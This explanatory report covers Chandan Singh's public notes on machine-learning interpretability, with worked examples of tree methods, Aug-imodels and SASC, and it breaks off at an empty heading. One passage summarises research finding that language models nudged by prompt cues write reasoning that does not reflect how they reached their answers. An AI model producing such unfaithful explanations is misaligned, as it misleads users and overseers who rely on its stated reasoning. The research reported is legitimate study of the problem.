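# Chandan Singh's Research Notes on Interpretability and Machine Learning (csinva.io)

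## The website, its author and how the notes are written

Chandan Singh is a senior researcher at Microsoft Research who works on interpretability, the study of how people can understand what a machine-learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Singh has kept public notes on the subject since a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and they are now at csinva.io. The notes cover hundreds of papers on interpretability, language models, statistics and neuroscience, mostly in terse bullet points, and assume a good deal of knowledge. A newcomer needs perhaps half a dozen ideas to follow them, and one medical example covers nearly all of these.

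### A model that predicts a patient's risk

A doctor might use a machine-learning model to predict which patients will develop diabetes. The model is a procedure, learned by a computer from the records of past patients, that turns facts about a patient into a prediction. Each of these facts, such as age or blood sugar, is called a feature. *imodels* (Singh, Nasseri and Yu, 2022), a blog post about a software package of the same name, uses a dataset of this kind, which lists eight risk factors for each person and whether they developed diabetes within five years.

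The simplest models are short enough to read. A decision tree makes a prediction by asking a series of yes/no questions, such as whether blood sugar is above some threshold and, if so, whether the patient is over 40. An additive model scores each feature separately, such as age or blood sugar, and adds the scores to get the risk. The diabetes model in the post combines the two ideas. Its algorithm, FIGS (Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums), grows several small trees and adds up their outputs. The model used three key features and had an AUC of 0.820 on patients outside the training data. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who fell ill than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

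Using a model that people can read directly, like this one, is called intrinsic interpretability. Many models are far too big for that. A neural network may contain billions of numbers, and nobody can look through them and see why one patient came out as high-risk, so people call it a black box. Post hoc interpretability means explaining a model after it has been trained, and the model doesn't have to be simple. A common form of explanation is feature importance, a score for how much one input contributes to the output. For a given patient, blood sugar might account for most of the predicted risk and age for a little. One way to get such scores is to change an input and see how the prediction changes.

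A short tree may be too crude to predict well, but the doctor can read the model itself. A post hoc explanation leaves a strong model unchanged, but the explanation can be wrong about how that model works. In the post, Singh and colleagues favor readable models and argue that in many cases they perform just as well. The diabetes example is weak support for this claim because they give no score for a black box on the same data, so a reader can't tell whether the simple model performs worse, or by how much.

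Trees need their features as numbers or categories, but much of a hospital's information about a patient is in text written by doctors. Language models can help with this. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next words, and it can answer questions about a passage it is given. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which gives one of Singh's two main note pages its title.

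### From neurons to Microsoft Research

Singh came to interpretability from neuroscience. Singh's home page from about 2020, when Singh was a PhD candidate at Berkeley, lists eleven papers and tags each by subject. All four from 2017 and 2018 are tagged as neuroscience. In one of them, Singh and Levy studied whether a type of neuron in the cortex can carry information in the length of the gaps between its pulses. Another, by a larger team, was about reconstructing the wiring of brain tissue from images. None of the seven from 2019 and 2020 has the neuroscience tag. Most of these are about explaining neural networks and collections of decision trees, and one is about forecasting COVID-19 deaths by US county.

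Singh finished the PhD in electrical engineering and computer science in 2022, with Bin Yu as adviser and the thesis *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning*. In the abstract, Singh argues that an explanation has to serve a real problem and a real audience, and the thesis takes its problems from cosmology, cell biology and medicine. It starts from a definition of interpretability that Singh and colleagues published in 2019. It then covers interactions in neural networks, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, followed by small rule-based models and finally open-source software and data. Singh's slides for the thesis talk, *Useful interpretations for machine learning in science & medicine*, include a diagram of the working method as a cycle that starts with the problem, the data and the audience, moves on to the model and its post hoc analysis, and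 then repeats.

Singh's publications at Microsoft Research go back to September 2022. Much of the work described in Microsoft's profile of Singh, in a copy from March 2026, involves language models. Singh uses them to build readable models and also works on steering them. Singh has also returned to neuroscience, using language models and brain scans to study how the brain represents language, with the Huth lab at the University of Texas at Austin. Some of the papers are by students whom Singh helped to mentor, such as *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025). *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues), a more recent paper, is about statistical tools for AI agents, rather than people, to interpret.

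### The site and its repository

The site's source files are in a public GitHub repository under the username csinva. GitHub can publish a repository named in the form username.github.io as a website at that address, which is why older links to the notes point to csinva.github.io. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as created on 17 November 2016, probably some months before Singh began his PhD, which seems to have been in 2017.

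By 28 May 2024 the repository's listed home page was csinva.io. The exact date of the change is unclear. The address has stayed the same since, and in May 2026 it was the home page listed on Singh's profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In August 2026 the notes repository was still one of the six projects pinned on csinva's GitHub profile.

The repository has a folder for each kind of material:

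- Slides for talks and for teaching, including a set from a machine-learning course at Berkeley.
- Research overviews, which summarise recent papers in an area. The interpretability page is one of these.
- Notes and cheat sheets from courses and subjects between computer science, statistics and neuroscience.
- Blog posts, of which there are few.

Nearly all of it is in markdown, a plain-text format that uses simple symbols for headings and bullets. Each note page has a "view markdown" link at the top, so readers can open and copy the raw text.

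Around 2020 Singh offered visitors "a rough set of notes/posts" that might serve as a reference. In the README, the repository's front page, Singh writes of "compulsively taking / improving" the notes since the PhD and hopes that they are helpful. This wording is from the version of about August 2025 that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Because Singh revises existing pages, a page has no single publication date to cite, and a statement about its content holds only for a particular copy. This report describes copies of the two main pages, on interpretability and on transformers, from April 2024. Singh kept changing the repository for at least a year after that, so the live pages may well contain more.

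### The blog posts

The README highlights three posts, including the *imodels* post with the diabetes example, which first appeared on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab.

Another, *Paper writing tips / nitpicks* (2023), is a growing list of advice for people who submit to machine-learning conferences. Singh warns at the start that all of it is opinion, stated as fact to save space. He advises giving each figure a single message, removing whatever distracts from it, and splitting a figure that makes several points. For plots with many curves, he recommends colouring only the few that matter.

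The remaining post, from 2022, describes an experiment in forecasting research by predicting paper titles. Its text is available on Ecosyste.ms. Singh first gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, an author's five latest titles and asked for another. When given Singh's own titles, GPT-3 included among its answers "Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning", the title of a paper two other researchers had published in 2018.

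Singh then further trained a smaller model, GPT-Neo, on 98,388 titles of AI papers from before April 2022 and used it to generate 5,000 titles for 2022. Singh matched each one to the closest of about 15,000 real titles from April to October of that year, using BLEU, which measures how many runs of words two texts share. The generated titles were plausible but vague. Where the model had "Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks", the closest real title had "Sparse vicious attacks". The test was also lenient, since a bland title will usually resemble at least one of 15,000 real ones. Singh calls the exercise a toy step.

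### One entry, taken apart

Most of the work has gone into the note pages, whose basic unit is an entry on a single paper. A good example is on the *interpretability* page, in the transformers subsection under intrinsic interpretability.

The entry opens with the paper's full title, "CHiLL: Zero-shot Custom Interpretable Feature Extraction from Clinical Notes with Large Language Models", followed by the authors and year in brackets. Singh shortens the author list to the surnames of the first and last authors, in lower case, giving "mcinerney, ..wallace, 2023". The last author of a machine-learning paper is often the senior one, so readers who know the field can still guess whose group the work came from.

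A bullet one level down gives the idea. A language model answers a question about a patient's records, such as whether the patient has a chronic illness, and the answer becomes a feature in a linear model. (A linear model, the simplest kind of additive model, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.) A few words in brackets identify the language model as Google's Flan-T5. The next bullet lists the features, which are ten ICD codes (the standard codes hospitals use to record diagnoses) and two plain questions, one about chronic illness and one about whether the condition is life-threatening.

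In the diabetes example, the language model reads the records and a simple linear model makes the prediction from its answers, so a doctor can check those answers against the records and then look at the linear model's weights. Singh does not say what the linear model predicted or how well it did.

Other entries include results. The one for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2019) has three bullets on an experiment with human participants. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at simulating its predictions. They were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped, and the extra transparency made them worse at catching its large mistakes. Many other entries consist only of a title.

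The shortest comments work as reminders for someone who knows the paper, but they can mislead anyone who has not read it. Singh's one-line comment on a 2015 study of pneumonia risk by Caruana and colleagues is that an additive model finds interesting patterns, for example that asthma decreases pneumonia risk. The researchers were predicting which pneumonia patients would die, and in their data those with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. Singh's comment omits the point of the example, which is that the researchers could spot this danger because the model was readable.

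Singh also criticises some of the work in the notes. On the *transformers* page, Singh calls the experiments for one method of writing prompts, the instructions people give to a language model, "relatively weak", with three datasets and one rival method for comparison. At the top of the same page, Singh admits to a bias "towards things I find cool" and names neuroscience, trees and automatic science. These are largely the subjects of Singh's own research, and the page is not a systematic survey. The *interpretability* page is organised more conventionally. Singh took most of its order from the 2019 review that also contains the definition, and drew on a textbook by Christoph Molnar. Several sections explain their topic in a few sentences before listing papers, so parts of the page read like lecture notes.

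Each of the two main pages links to the other near the top. Further down, the interpretability page also links to notes on logic and on feature interactions, and to the imodels package for code. Singh sometimes lists a paper more than once, since many belong under more than one heading. For example, a paper by Singh, Askari, Caruana and Gao on using language models to build better trees and additive models is listed on the interpretability page under both additive models and transformers, and the part about trees has a separate entry on the transformers page.

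## Up to 2022: notes and research on simple models and on explaining neural networks

Singh built the interpretability page around a definition from 2019, and most of Singh's research up to 2022 fits that definition. Some of this research was meant to make small, readable models predict better, and the rest was meant to find out what neural networks had learned and correct them when they had learned the wrong thing.

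### The 2019 definition

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines its subject as the use of models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different knowledge from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

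They give three criteria for choosing a method:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. A good average score isn't enough, since the errors may fall mostly on one group, or the model may change a lot when it has slightly less data to learn from.
- Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully an explanation captures what the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the explanation gives its audience insight into their problem.

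Someone who hopes to learn about diabetes from a black-box model needs both kinds of accuracy. They will learn something false if the model has picked up a false pattern, even when the explanation is faithful, or if the explanation misdescribes a correct model.

Descriptive accuracy and predictive accuracy often conflict, since a short decision tree usually does better on the first and a neural network on the second. Murdoch and colleagues recommend simple models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post hoc methods where only a complicated model predicts well enough.

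The original wording refers to relationships in the data. The later wording, which *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) quotes, adds those "learned by the model". This addition matters for audits, because if a lending model relies on race, that is worth knowing even if it teaches us nothing about who repays loans. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) still uses the three criteria, as the first tier of a scheme for evaluating interpretation methods, and recommends several measures of predictive accuracy instead of one average.

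### A walk through the interpretability page

Singh calls this the most useful definition of *interpretability* and concludes from it that interpretability is defined only for a specific audience and problem. For a method said to help people understand radiology models, the right test is whether radiologists make better diagnoses with it, and a method that passes could still be useless to a bank.

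The page nevertheless lists tests that don't require radiologists. In one, researchers paste an irrelevant object, such as a dog, into the training images and check that the explanation gives it little importance. In another, they delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much its accuracy falls.

This part of the page covers problems with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that many methods produce nearly the same maps for a trained network as for one with random weights. Other researchers altered a network so that its predictions stayed accurate but its maps highlighted a completely different object. LIME and SHAP, two popular ways of scoring features, can fail in a similar way. Both feed the model altered inputs, so a dishonest developer can build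 a model that uses race on real people but not on the altered inputs.

Singh also lists studies of the people who read explanations. In a 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists using SHAP and a package of additive models. In Singh's summary, the data scientists "over-trust and misuse interpretability tools", and few could accurately describe the charts in front of them. Under the same heading, Singh lists the 2019 experiment in which a clear model made people worse at catching its large mistakes, and attributes that result to information overload. Both results are awkward for anyone who favours simple models, as Singh does, because additive models and short lists of weights are supposed to be easy to read.

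The part on intrinsic interpretability starts with rules. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that a reader goes through in order, and a rule set is a collection of rules that may overlap and be combined by voting. One reason to keep them short is a psychological finding that young adults can hold only three to five meaningful items in working memory. The notes then cover decision trees. Most algorithms build a tree greedily, choosing the best next question without looking ahead. Newer ones search for the tree with the lowest total of prediction error plus a fixed penalty per leaf (an end point where the tree makes a prediction). Finding the best tree is so hard in general that these algorithms depend on shortcuts to rule out most candidates.

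Singh notes that an additive model's readability depends on how clear each term is and how many terms there are. Prototype models classify inputs by resemblance. The best-known, ProtoPNet, compares patches of a new image with patches of training images, so a user can see, for example, that the bird's wing matched a sparrow's wing in a training image.

The part on post hoc methods is at least as long. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, measure the average change in the prediction from adding a feature to each possible set of the other features. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. Their main flaw, which Singh explains well, is that the software gives every patient the same value, say an age of 90, even patients who are pregnant. ALE plots avoid this by using only patients who are already close to 90 and measuring how the prediction changes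 over a small range of ages.

Singh gives interactions their own part and warns that they are very hard to define. If an outcome is a times b, the two features interact, but the logarithm of the outcome is log a plus log b, which has no interaction. So whether two features interact can depend on the scale chosen for the outcome.

Near the end, the page covers sets of models that fit the same data about equally well but may rely on different features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici therefore measure the most and the least that any good model relies on a given feature. They applied this to data behind COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, to see whether an accurate model could avoid relying on race and sex, which can't be determined by explaining a single model.

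### How the page grew

A copy on another site has an older version of the *interpretability* note, probably from 2022. It already contains the definition and the radiology example, almost word for word, as well as the main division into intrinsic and post hoc methods and the entries on both user studies.

By April 2024 Singh had reorganised the part on evaluation. User studies, previously scattered through one long list, had their own heading, as did saliency maps. He had also added subsections on decision diagrams (trees whose branches can rejoin) and transformers to the part on intrinsic models, and the pneumonia entry to the additive models. The coverage of symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits the data, had grown from a handful of papers to a long list, many of them using neural networks to propose the formula.

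The older text ends with dozens of papers under "misc new papers", most of them listed by title only. The 2024 copy has a section on AI safety in its place, and Singh had moved at least one of the loose papers to the post hoc methods. The additions on transformers came as Singh's research was moving to language models. The section on trees changed less, and both versions list the two tree methods that Singh helped develop.

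### Hierarchical shrinkage

Suppose a decision tree is trained on 100 patients, half of whom have the disease. The first question puts ten of them in one branch, and eight of those ten are ill. The second question puts five of the ten in a leaf, and all five are ill. An ordinary tree will then predict a 100% risk for any new patient who reaches that leaf, based on five people.

Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, a paper that Singh co-wrote, leave the tree's questions alone and change only its predictions. They treat a prediction as the average at the top of the tree plus a series of steps, one for each question on the way down, and shrink each step:

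prediction = top average + sum of (node average − parent average) / (1 + λ/N)

N is the number of training samples in the parent node, and the user chooses λ, usually by trying several values on held-out data. A larger λ shrinks every step more, and steps from parent nodes with fewer samples shrink the most.

With λ = 10, the first step in the example is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Its parent has 100 patients, so the divisor is 1.1 and the step becomes 0.27. The second step is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. Its parent has ten patients, so the divisor is 2 and the step becomes 0.1. The prediction is 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.1, or about 0.87 instead of 1.0.

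XGBoost, a popular program for building collections of trees, has a cruder version that shrinks each leaf's prediction directly towards the overall average. With the same λ and five patients in the leaf, it would predict 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + 10/5), or about 0.67. This also greatly reduces the first step, which hierarchical shrinkage leaves almost unchanged. Hierarchical shrinkage generally predicted better in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues.

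The divisor comes from ridge regression. Each question in a tree can become a feature that is positive for samples on one side, negative for those on the other, and zero for samples that never reach the question. An ordinary linear regression on these features reproduces the tree exactly. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. Because the features are uncorrelated, the penalty shrinks each weight separately, dividing it by 1 + λ/N.

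Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 16 datasets with between 200 and about 20,000 samples. For 15-leaf trees grown with CART, the standard algorithm, shrinkage raised AUC by a relative 6.2% on average. It did not hurt accuracy on any dataset, and it helped most when there were few samples or many leaves. Shrinkage also works on random forests, which are black boxes that average many trees. It often matched the original forest's accuracy with a fifth of the trees, and SHAP scores varied less when the researchers retrained the forest on different random subsets of the data. This stability may matter as much as the accuracy, because an explanation that changes with every retraining isn't very useful. *Bayesian post-hoc regularization of random forests* (2023) later built on the method.

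### FIGS

Shrinkage can't fix a tree with the wrong shape. Suppose a patient's risk score is one point if test A is positive, plus one point if tests B and C are both positive. A single tree needs five splits, because after splitting on A it has to repeat the splits on B and C in both branches. Two trees whose outputs are added need only three splits in total.

Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, adapted CART to grow such sums of trees. The algorithm, FIGS, works like this:

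1. Start with no trees.
2. Work out what the current trees leave unexplained, by subtracting their summed prediction from the true outcome for each sample.
3. Find the best question to add at every leaf of every existing tree, and the best question with which to start a new tree.
4. Add whichever one question reduces the unexplained error most.
5. Repeat until the total number of questions reaches a limit that the user has set.

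In the example, if the tests are unrelated and each is positive half the time, the first question FIGS adds is about A. A question about B then helps more in a new tree, where it applies to all the patients, than under one answer to A, where it applies to half. So FIGS starts a second tree with B and adds C beneath it, which gives the exact rule with three questions.

Some theory also supports the gain. If an outcome is a sum of smooth effects of ten separate features, halving the error of a single tree can take 64 times as much data, compared with about three times as much for the best possible sum of trees. The proof assumes that the right structure for the trees is already known, so it shows what sums of trees can do but doesn't guarantee that FIGS will find the right trees.

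The medical test was on children in emergency departments. Doctors there want a rule that misses almost no serious injuries but spares as many uninjured children as possible a CT scan, which involves radiation. Tan and colleagues fixed the share of injuries that each model had to catch and compared how many uninjured children it correctly cleared. They also tried a variant, G-FIGS, that fits one model for children under two and another for older children. Each model learns from all the children but gives most weight to those who resemble its own age group. These are the results when a model had to catch 96% of injuries:

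| Injury | Children | Injured | Cleared by CART | Cleared by FIGS | Cleared by G-FIGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 42,428 | 376 | 7.8% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| Neck (cervical spine) | 3,313 | 540 | 1.5% | 24.2% | 28.4% |
| Abdomen | 12,044 | 203 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 11.7% |

The gain for neck injuries is large. For abdominal injuries, plain FIGS was no better than CART, and when the models had to detect 98% of brain injuries, it did worse than CART (0.4% against 2.1%). Tan and colleagues say the models need validation at other hospitals before anyone uses them.

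For neck injuries in the youngest children, G-FIGS produced three trees, which roughly cover symptoms, how the injury happened and how severe it was. This is convenient for a doctor, but Tan and colleagues warn that a division into trees doesn't prove that the causes of injury divide the same way.

### imodels and the cost in accuracy

Both methods are in imodels, the Python package that Singh helps to develop. It collects readable models, including rule lists and rule sets, from many research groups. Its models use the same commands as scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, so someone who already has a scikit-learn tree can try FIGS by changing a line or two of code. Hierarchical shrinkage is even easier to add because it needs only the finished tree, not the original data.

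The 2022 *imodels* post gave no black-box score for its diabetes example, so it doesn't show whether the readable model predicted worse, which is the usual objection to such models. Tan and colleagues did compare FIGS with a black box, a random forest of 100 trees, on six classification datasets. FIGS beat the forest with fewer than 15 questions on two of them, one about credit (30,000 people) and one about reoffending (6,172). They report no such win on the other four. On the smallest, about diabetes, FIGS did very well with fewer than ten questions and then began to overfit, meaning it learned accidents of the training data.

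Averaging the predictions of 100 FIGS models beat random forests by an average of 0.013 AUC and XGBoost by 0.015. This supports the algorithm, but 100 sums of trees are too many for a person to read, so it isn't evidence that readable models perform this well.

The objection holds for some datasets but not in general, and the only way to know whether it holds for a particular dataset is to fit both kinds of model and compare them. This conclusion is closer to the 2019 review, where Murdoch and colleagues accept that simplicity can reduce accuracy, than to the more confident *imodels* post. Tan and colleagues measure readability by the number of questions, though they acknowledge that it depends on context. The standard on Singh's own page would instead require testing whether doctors make better decisions with the model.

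### Explaining and correcting neural networks

All these datasets had meaningful features, such as age or a test result. In a photograph the features are pixels, and a short list of questions about single pixels isn't enough to identify what it shows. For data like this, Singh worked on post hoc methods.

Scores for single words or pixels miss how they combine. In "not very good", "good" is positive on its own, "very good" is more so, and "not" reverses the phrase. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018; published at ICLR 2019) explains a prediction by building up such groups. To score a group of words, the method tracks two quantities through the network's layers, the group's contribution and the contribution of everything else, which always add up to the network's output. It starts with single words, adds neighbouring words where this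 changes the score most, and continues until it reaches the full sentence. The reader sees the phrases and their scores at each stage.

They tested this on eleven graduate students, who saw explanations from two networks, one a copy of the other with some of its weights scrambled, and had to say which was more accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the students did better than guessing with only the new method out of the four tested. With so few students, though, its lead over the other methods could have been chance (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). The students also ranked it clearly highest for making them trust the network, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because data scientists readily over-trust such tools.

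In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), a paper for the 2020 ICML conference, Rieger, Singh and colleagues used the same scores to change a network. Normal training penalises wrong predictions. They added a penalty for wrong explanations, which applies when the network relies on something that a person has marked as irrelevant.

Their main example is a set of skin images in which about half the harmless growths, and none of the cancers, have a colourful patch next to them. A network trained on these images learns that a patch means no cancer, which doesn't help it diagnose patients without one. Rieger and colleagues marked the patches automatically and penalised the network for relying on them. On test images without patches, the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the cancers and raises few false alarms, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the images with patches out of the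 training data gave 0.59, so more than half of the improvement did not require an explanation method.

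## From 2022 to 2026: notes and research on language models

When Singh's first Microsoft papers appeared in 2022, language models could already write fluent text and answer questions about it. They posed a new problem for interpretability because they were far larger than the networks in Singh's earlier work, but they were also a new tool for it because they could put explanations into words. The notes cover both topics, while Singh's own research has mostly been about using language models to explain things.

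### The transformers page

The *transformers* page is easiest to follow from the end, where Singh explains how a transformer works. For each word in a text, the network computes how much weight to give every other word, then combines information from those words in proportion to their weights. This is called attention.

The page begins with a list of models that includes BERT (2018), which learned by filling in missing words; GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion adjustable numbers; and GPT-4 (2023). The April 2024 copy of the page predates the models that reason at length before they answer.

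Much of the next part, on prompting, covers automatic searches for the best prompt. In iPrompt, one of Singh's own methods, a language model proposes prompts that might describe the pattern in a dataset, keeps those that lead to accurate predictions and uses them to propose more. The winning prompt could then serve as an explanation of the data, though a prompt that works may not describe the task. Singh also lists a 2022 paper in which Webson and Pavlick found that models can learn a task well from deliberately irrelevant prompts.

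Chaining means feeding the output of one model call into another. Tree-Prompt (2023), which Singh helped develop, arranges prompts in a decision tree, so the answer to one prompt determines which prompt comes next.

The part on adaptation covers ways to fit a trained model to a new task. Retraining the whole model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often change only a few of its weights, or add small new layers and train just those. Merging combines several adapted copies of the same model, most simply by averaging their weights. Before merging, a method called DARE undoes a random share of each copy's changes and scales up the rest. If it undoes 90% of the changes, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten, which keeps the total change about the same.

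Model editing aims to change one thing about a model, such as a single fact, without changing anything else. To locate a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted a model's input and restored parts of its internal activity from a normal run to see which parts brought back the right answer. They then altered the weights there. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), which Singh co-wrote, increases the attention a model gives to chosen parts of the prompt without changing the weights.

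Singh also covers research on what the parts of a network do. One well-known finding is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. In November 2024 Singh wrote that this kind of research had "made cool findings but struggled to make them useful". Kim and colleagues tried to make this finding useful with their induction-head n-gram model. It predicts the next word by finding a similar passage earlier in the text and checking how that passage continued, so a reader can see where each prediction came from.

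### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Language models often give better answers if they write out their reasoning first. Singh lists more than a dozen papers on whether this reasoning actually explains the answers.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), or suggested an answer in the prompt. These cues could lead a model to choose a wrong answer and write reasoning that supported it but did not accurately explain how the model had reached it.

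Researchers at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by removing parts of it, inserting mistakes or rewording it, then checking whether the final answer changed. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Singh notes that larger models are less faithful by this measure. This could be fairly harmless, since a strong model may get an easy question right without reasoning through it.

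Singh's own methods avoid the problem in different ways. Aug-imodels makes its final predictions without the language model, and SASC tests the language model's explanation on new text.

### Aug-imodels

Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, proposed using a language model to build a readable model and then discarding it. The journal version is *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023). Its linear method, Aug-Linear, could learn to tell whether a film review is positive like this:

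1. Split the review into single words and short phrases.
2. Pass each one separately through BERT to get an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Add up the embeddings.
4. Learn one weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted total gives a score for the review.

Weighting the sum gives the same result as weighting each embedding and then adding, so every phrase has its own score. Suppose the whole review is "not bad", each embedding has only two numbers (BERT's have 768), and the weights are 2 and 1:

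| Phrase | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.3, 0.2 | −0.4 |
| bad | −0.8, 0.1 | −1.5 |
| not bad | 1.0, 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Total | −0.1, 1.0 | 0.8 |

The total is above zero, so the review counts as positive. These numbers are invented, but a model that Singh and colleagues fitted to real reviews also gave "not" and "bad" negative scores and "not bad" a positive one. After training, a table of phrases and their scores can replace BERT.

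An ordinary linear model has to learn a separate weight for every phrase, and in one set of financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases occurred only once. Aug-Linear learns the same number of weights however many phrases there are, and it can score phrases that weren't in its training data. A version trained on one- and two-word phrases scored three-word phrases with a rank correlation of 0.71 to human ratings, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary model trained on three-word phrases.

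Singh and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of several other models. TF-IDF is a standard way to weight words by how distinctive they are.

| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | SST2 reviews | Tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with TF-IDF | 84.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| GPT-3 | 39.6 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 45.1 | 64.5 |
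| BERT, trained on each dataset | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |

Aug-Linear closed about half the gap between the simple model and BERT, though it barely helped on tweets. Aug-Linear's win over GPT-3 means little because GPT-3 was given no training examples. When Aug-Linear handled the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT handled the rest, accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone.

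Singh and colleagues call the result completely transparent, which is fair for a single prediction, since a reader can see what each phrase contributed. But the SST2 data contain 108,800 distinct three-word phrases, so the full table of scores is too long to read. The table also doesn't show why BERT's embeddings give a phrase its score.

The tree version, Aug-Tree, starts with the phrase that an ordinary decision tree would split on, such as "not good". It prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and drops any that make the split worse. It then splits on whether the text contains any phrase on the list. Three PhD students rated how well the added phrases matched the original, and the average rating was above 4 out of 5 on every dataset. The trees were less accurate than the linear models, and some of the gains over ordinary trees were small.

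### SASC

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, set out to describe what a text module responds to. A text module is anything that takes in text and returns a number, such as a neuron in a language model. Their method, SASC (Summarize and Score), needs only these numbers and not the module's inner workings:

1. Run short phrases from a large collection of text through the module and keep the 50 with the highest responses. For one module the top phrases included "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples".
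2. Give GPT-3 a random 30 of the 50 and have it suggest five explanations, such as "food preparation".
3. For each explanation, have GPT-3 write ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't.
4. Run these sentences through the module. The explanation's score is the average response to the sentences that fit minus the average response to the others, measured in standard deviations of the module's usual responses.
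5. Keep the explanation with the highest score.

If GPT-3 invents an explanation, the module is unlikely to respond to sentences about it, so the explanation should get a low score.

To test SASC, Singh and colleagues built 54 modules that each responded to a known subject. SASC identified the subject correctly 88% of the time, and 75% without the scoring steps. When they added random noise to the modules' responses, the figures fell to 68% and 46%. Some of the wrong explanations were just too vague, such as "language" for a module that responded to ungrammatical text.

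They also compared SASC's explanations with human-written ones for 31 components of BERT, and SASC's scored higher for 61% of the components. The comparison favours SASC because SASC uses the same score to choose its explanations.

OpenAI researchers published a similar method at about the same time. According to Singh's summary on the *transformers* page, they have a model predict a neuron's activity from the explanation and check how well the predictions correlate with the real activity. This can reveal that an explanation leaves out part of what the neuron responds to. SASC uses only the strongest responses, so it can give a high score to an explanation that is true but incomplete.

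The modules can also be models of the brain. An fMRI scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Singh and colleagues used scans of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of stories, and trained a model to predict each voxel's response to the words. They then explained 1,500 of these models, though an explanation of such a model could still be wrong about the brain.

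Microsoft's *automated brain explanations* describes a later method, generative causal testing (2024), that checks this directly. A language model writes a story in which each paragraph matches one explanation, and researchers measure which brain areas respond to which paragraphs. These experiments reproduced known maps of the brain and suggested some new ones. The explanations were more accurate where the original models predicted brain activity well.

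### From yes/no questions to brain responses

The numbers in an ordinary embedding mean nothing individually. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), Singh and colleagues replaced these numbers with a language model's answers to yes/no questions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), which builds on this line of work, gives the example of the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health", which gets a 1 for "Is it about health?" and a 0 for "Is it about politics?"

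This method is similar to the one in the CHiLL entry, where a language model answers questions about patients, and to InBedder, another method in Singh's April 2024 notes. Unlike Aug-imodels, it needs the language model for every new text. Asking a hundred questions about a text takes a hundred model calls, and an incorrect answer puts a wrong number in the embedding.

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, used such questions to predict brain responses. A language model answered 35 questions about each short stretch of a story, such as whether it mentioned a number or a journey, and a linear model used the answers to predict the response of each voxel. Each question has a brain map showing where a "yes" raises or lowers activity. Singh and colleagues report that the 35 questions predict responses better than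 existing methods for both fMRI and ECoG, which records from electrodes placed on the brain.

A long April 2026 review in *Open reviews* accepts most of the fMRI results but disputes how much they show. The reviewer points out that embeddings from Llama, a language model from Meta, did clearly better than the questions in one of the three people, and that in another the questions' advantage disappeared when the analysis used all the voxels instead of a compressed version. Llama was also given only ten words at a time, a handicap for a model that can use long passages. The study reports a 43% improvement for models trained on just five stories, but by the reviewer's reading of the chart, this was a rise of only about 0.01 in correlation.

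The ECoG result is even weaker. According to the reviewer, the 35 questions alone were among the worst predictors of the ECoG data and did well only when combined with features of the sound.

The reviewer also asks whether a "journey" map explains anything. Another set of features could carry the same information and predict equally well, yet give different maps. Some maps are also hard to make sense of, such as those that link questions about texture to visual areas in people who were only listening. The reviewer would accept the claim that the questions perform about as well as Llama's embeddings and are easier to interpret. The evidence supports this claim, which is still a substantial result for 35 questions.

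### The 2024 position paper

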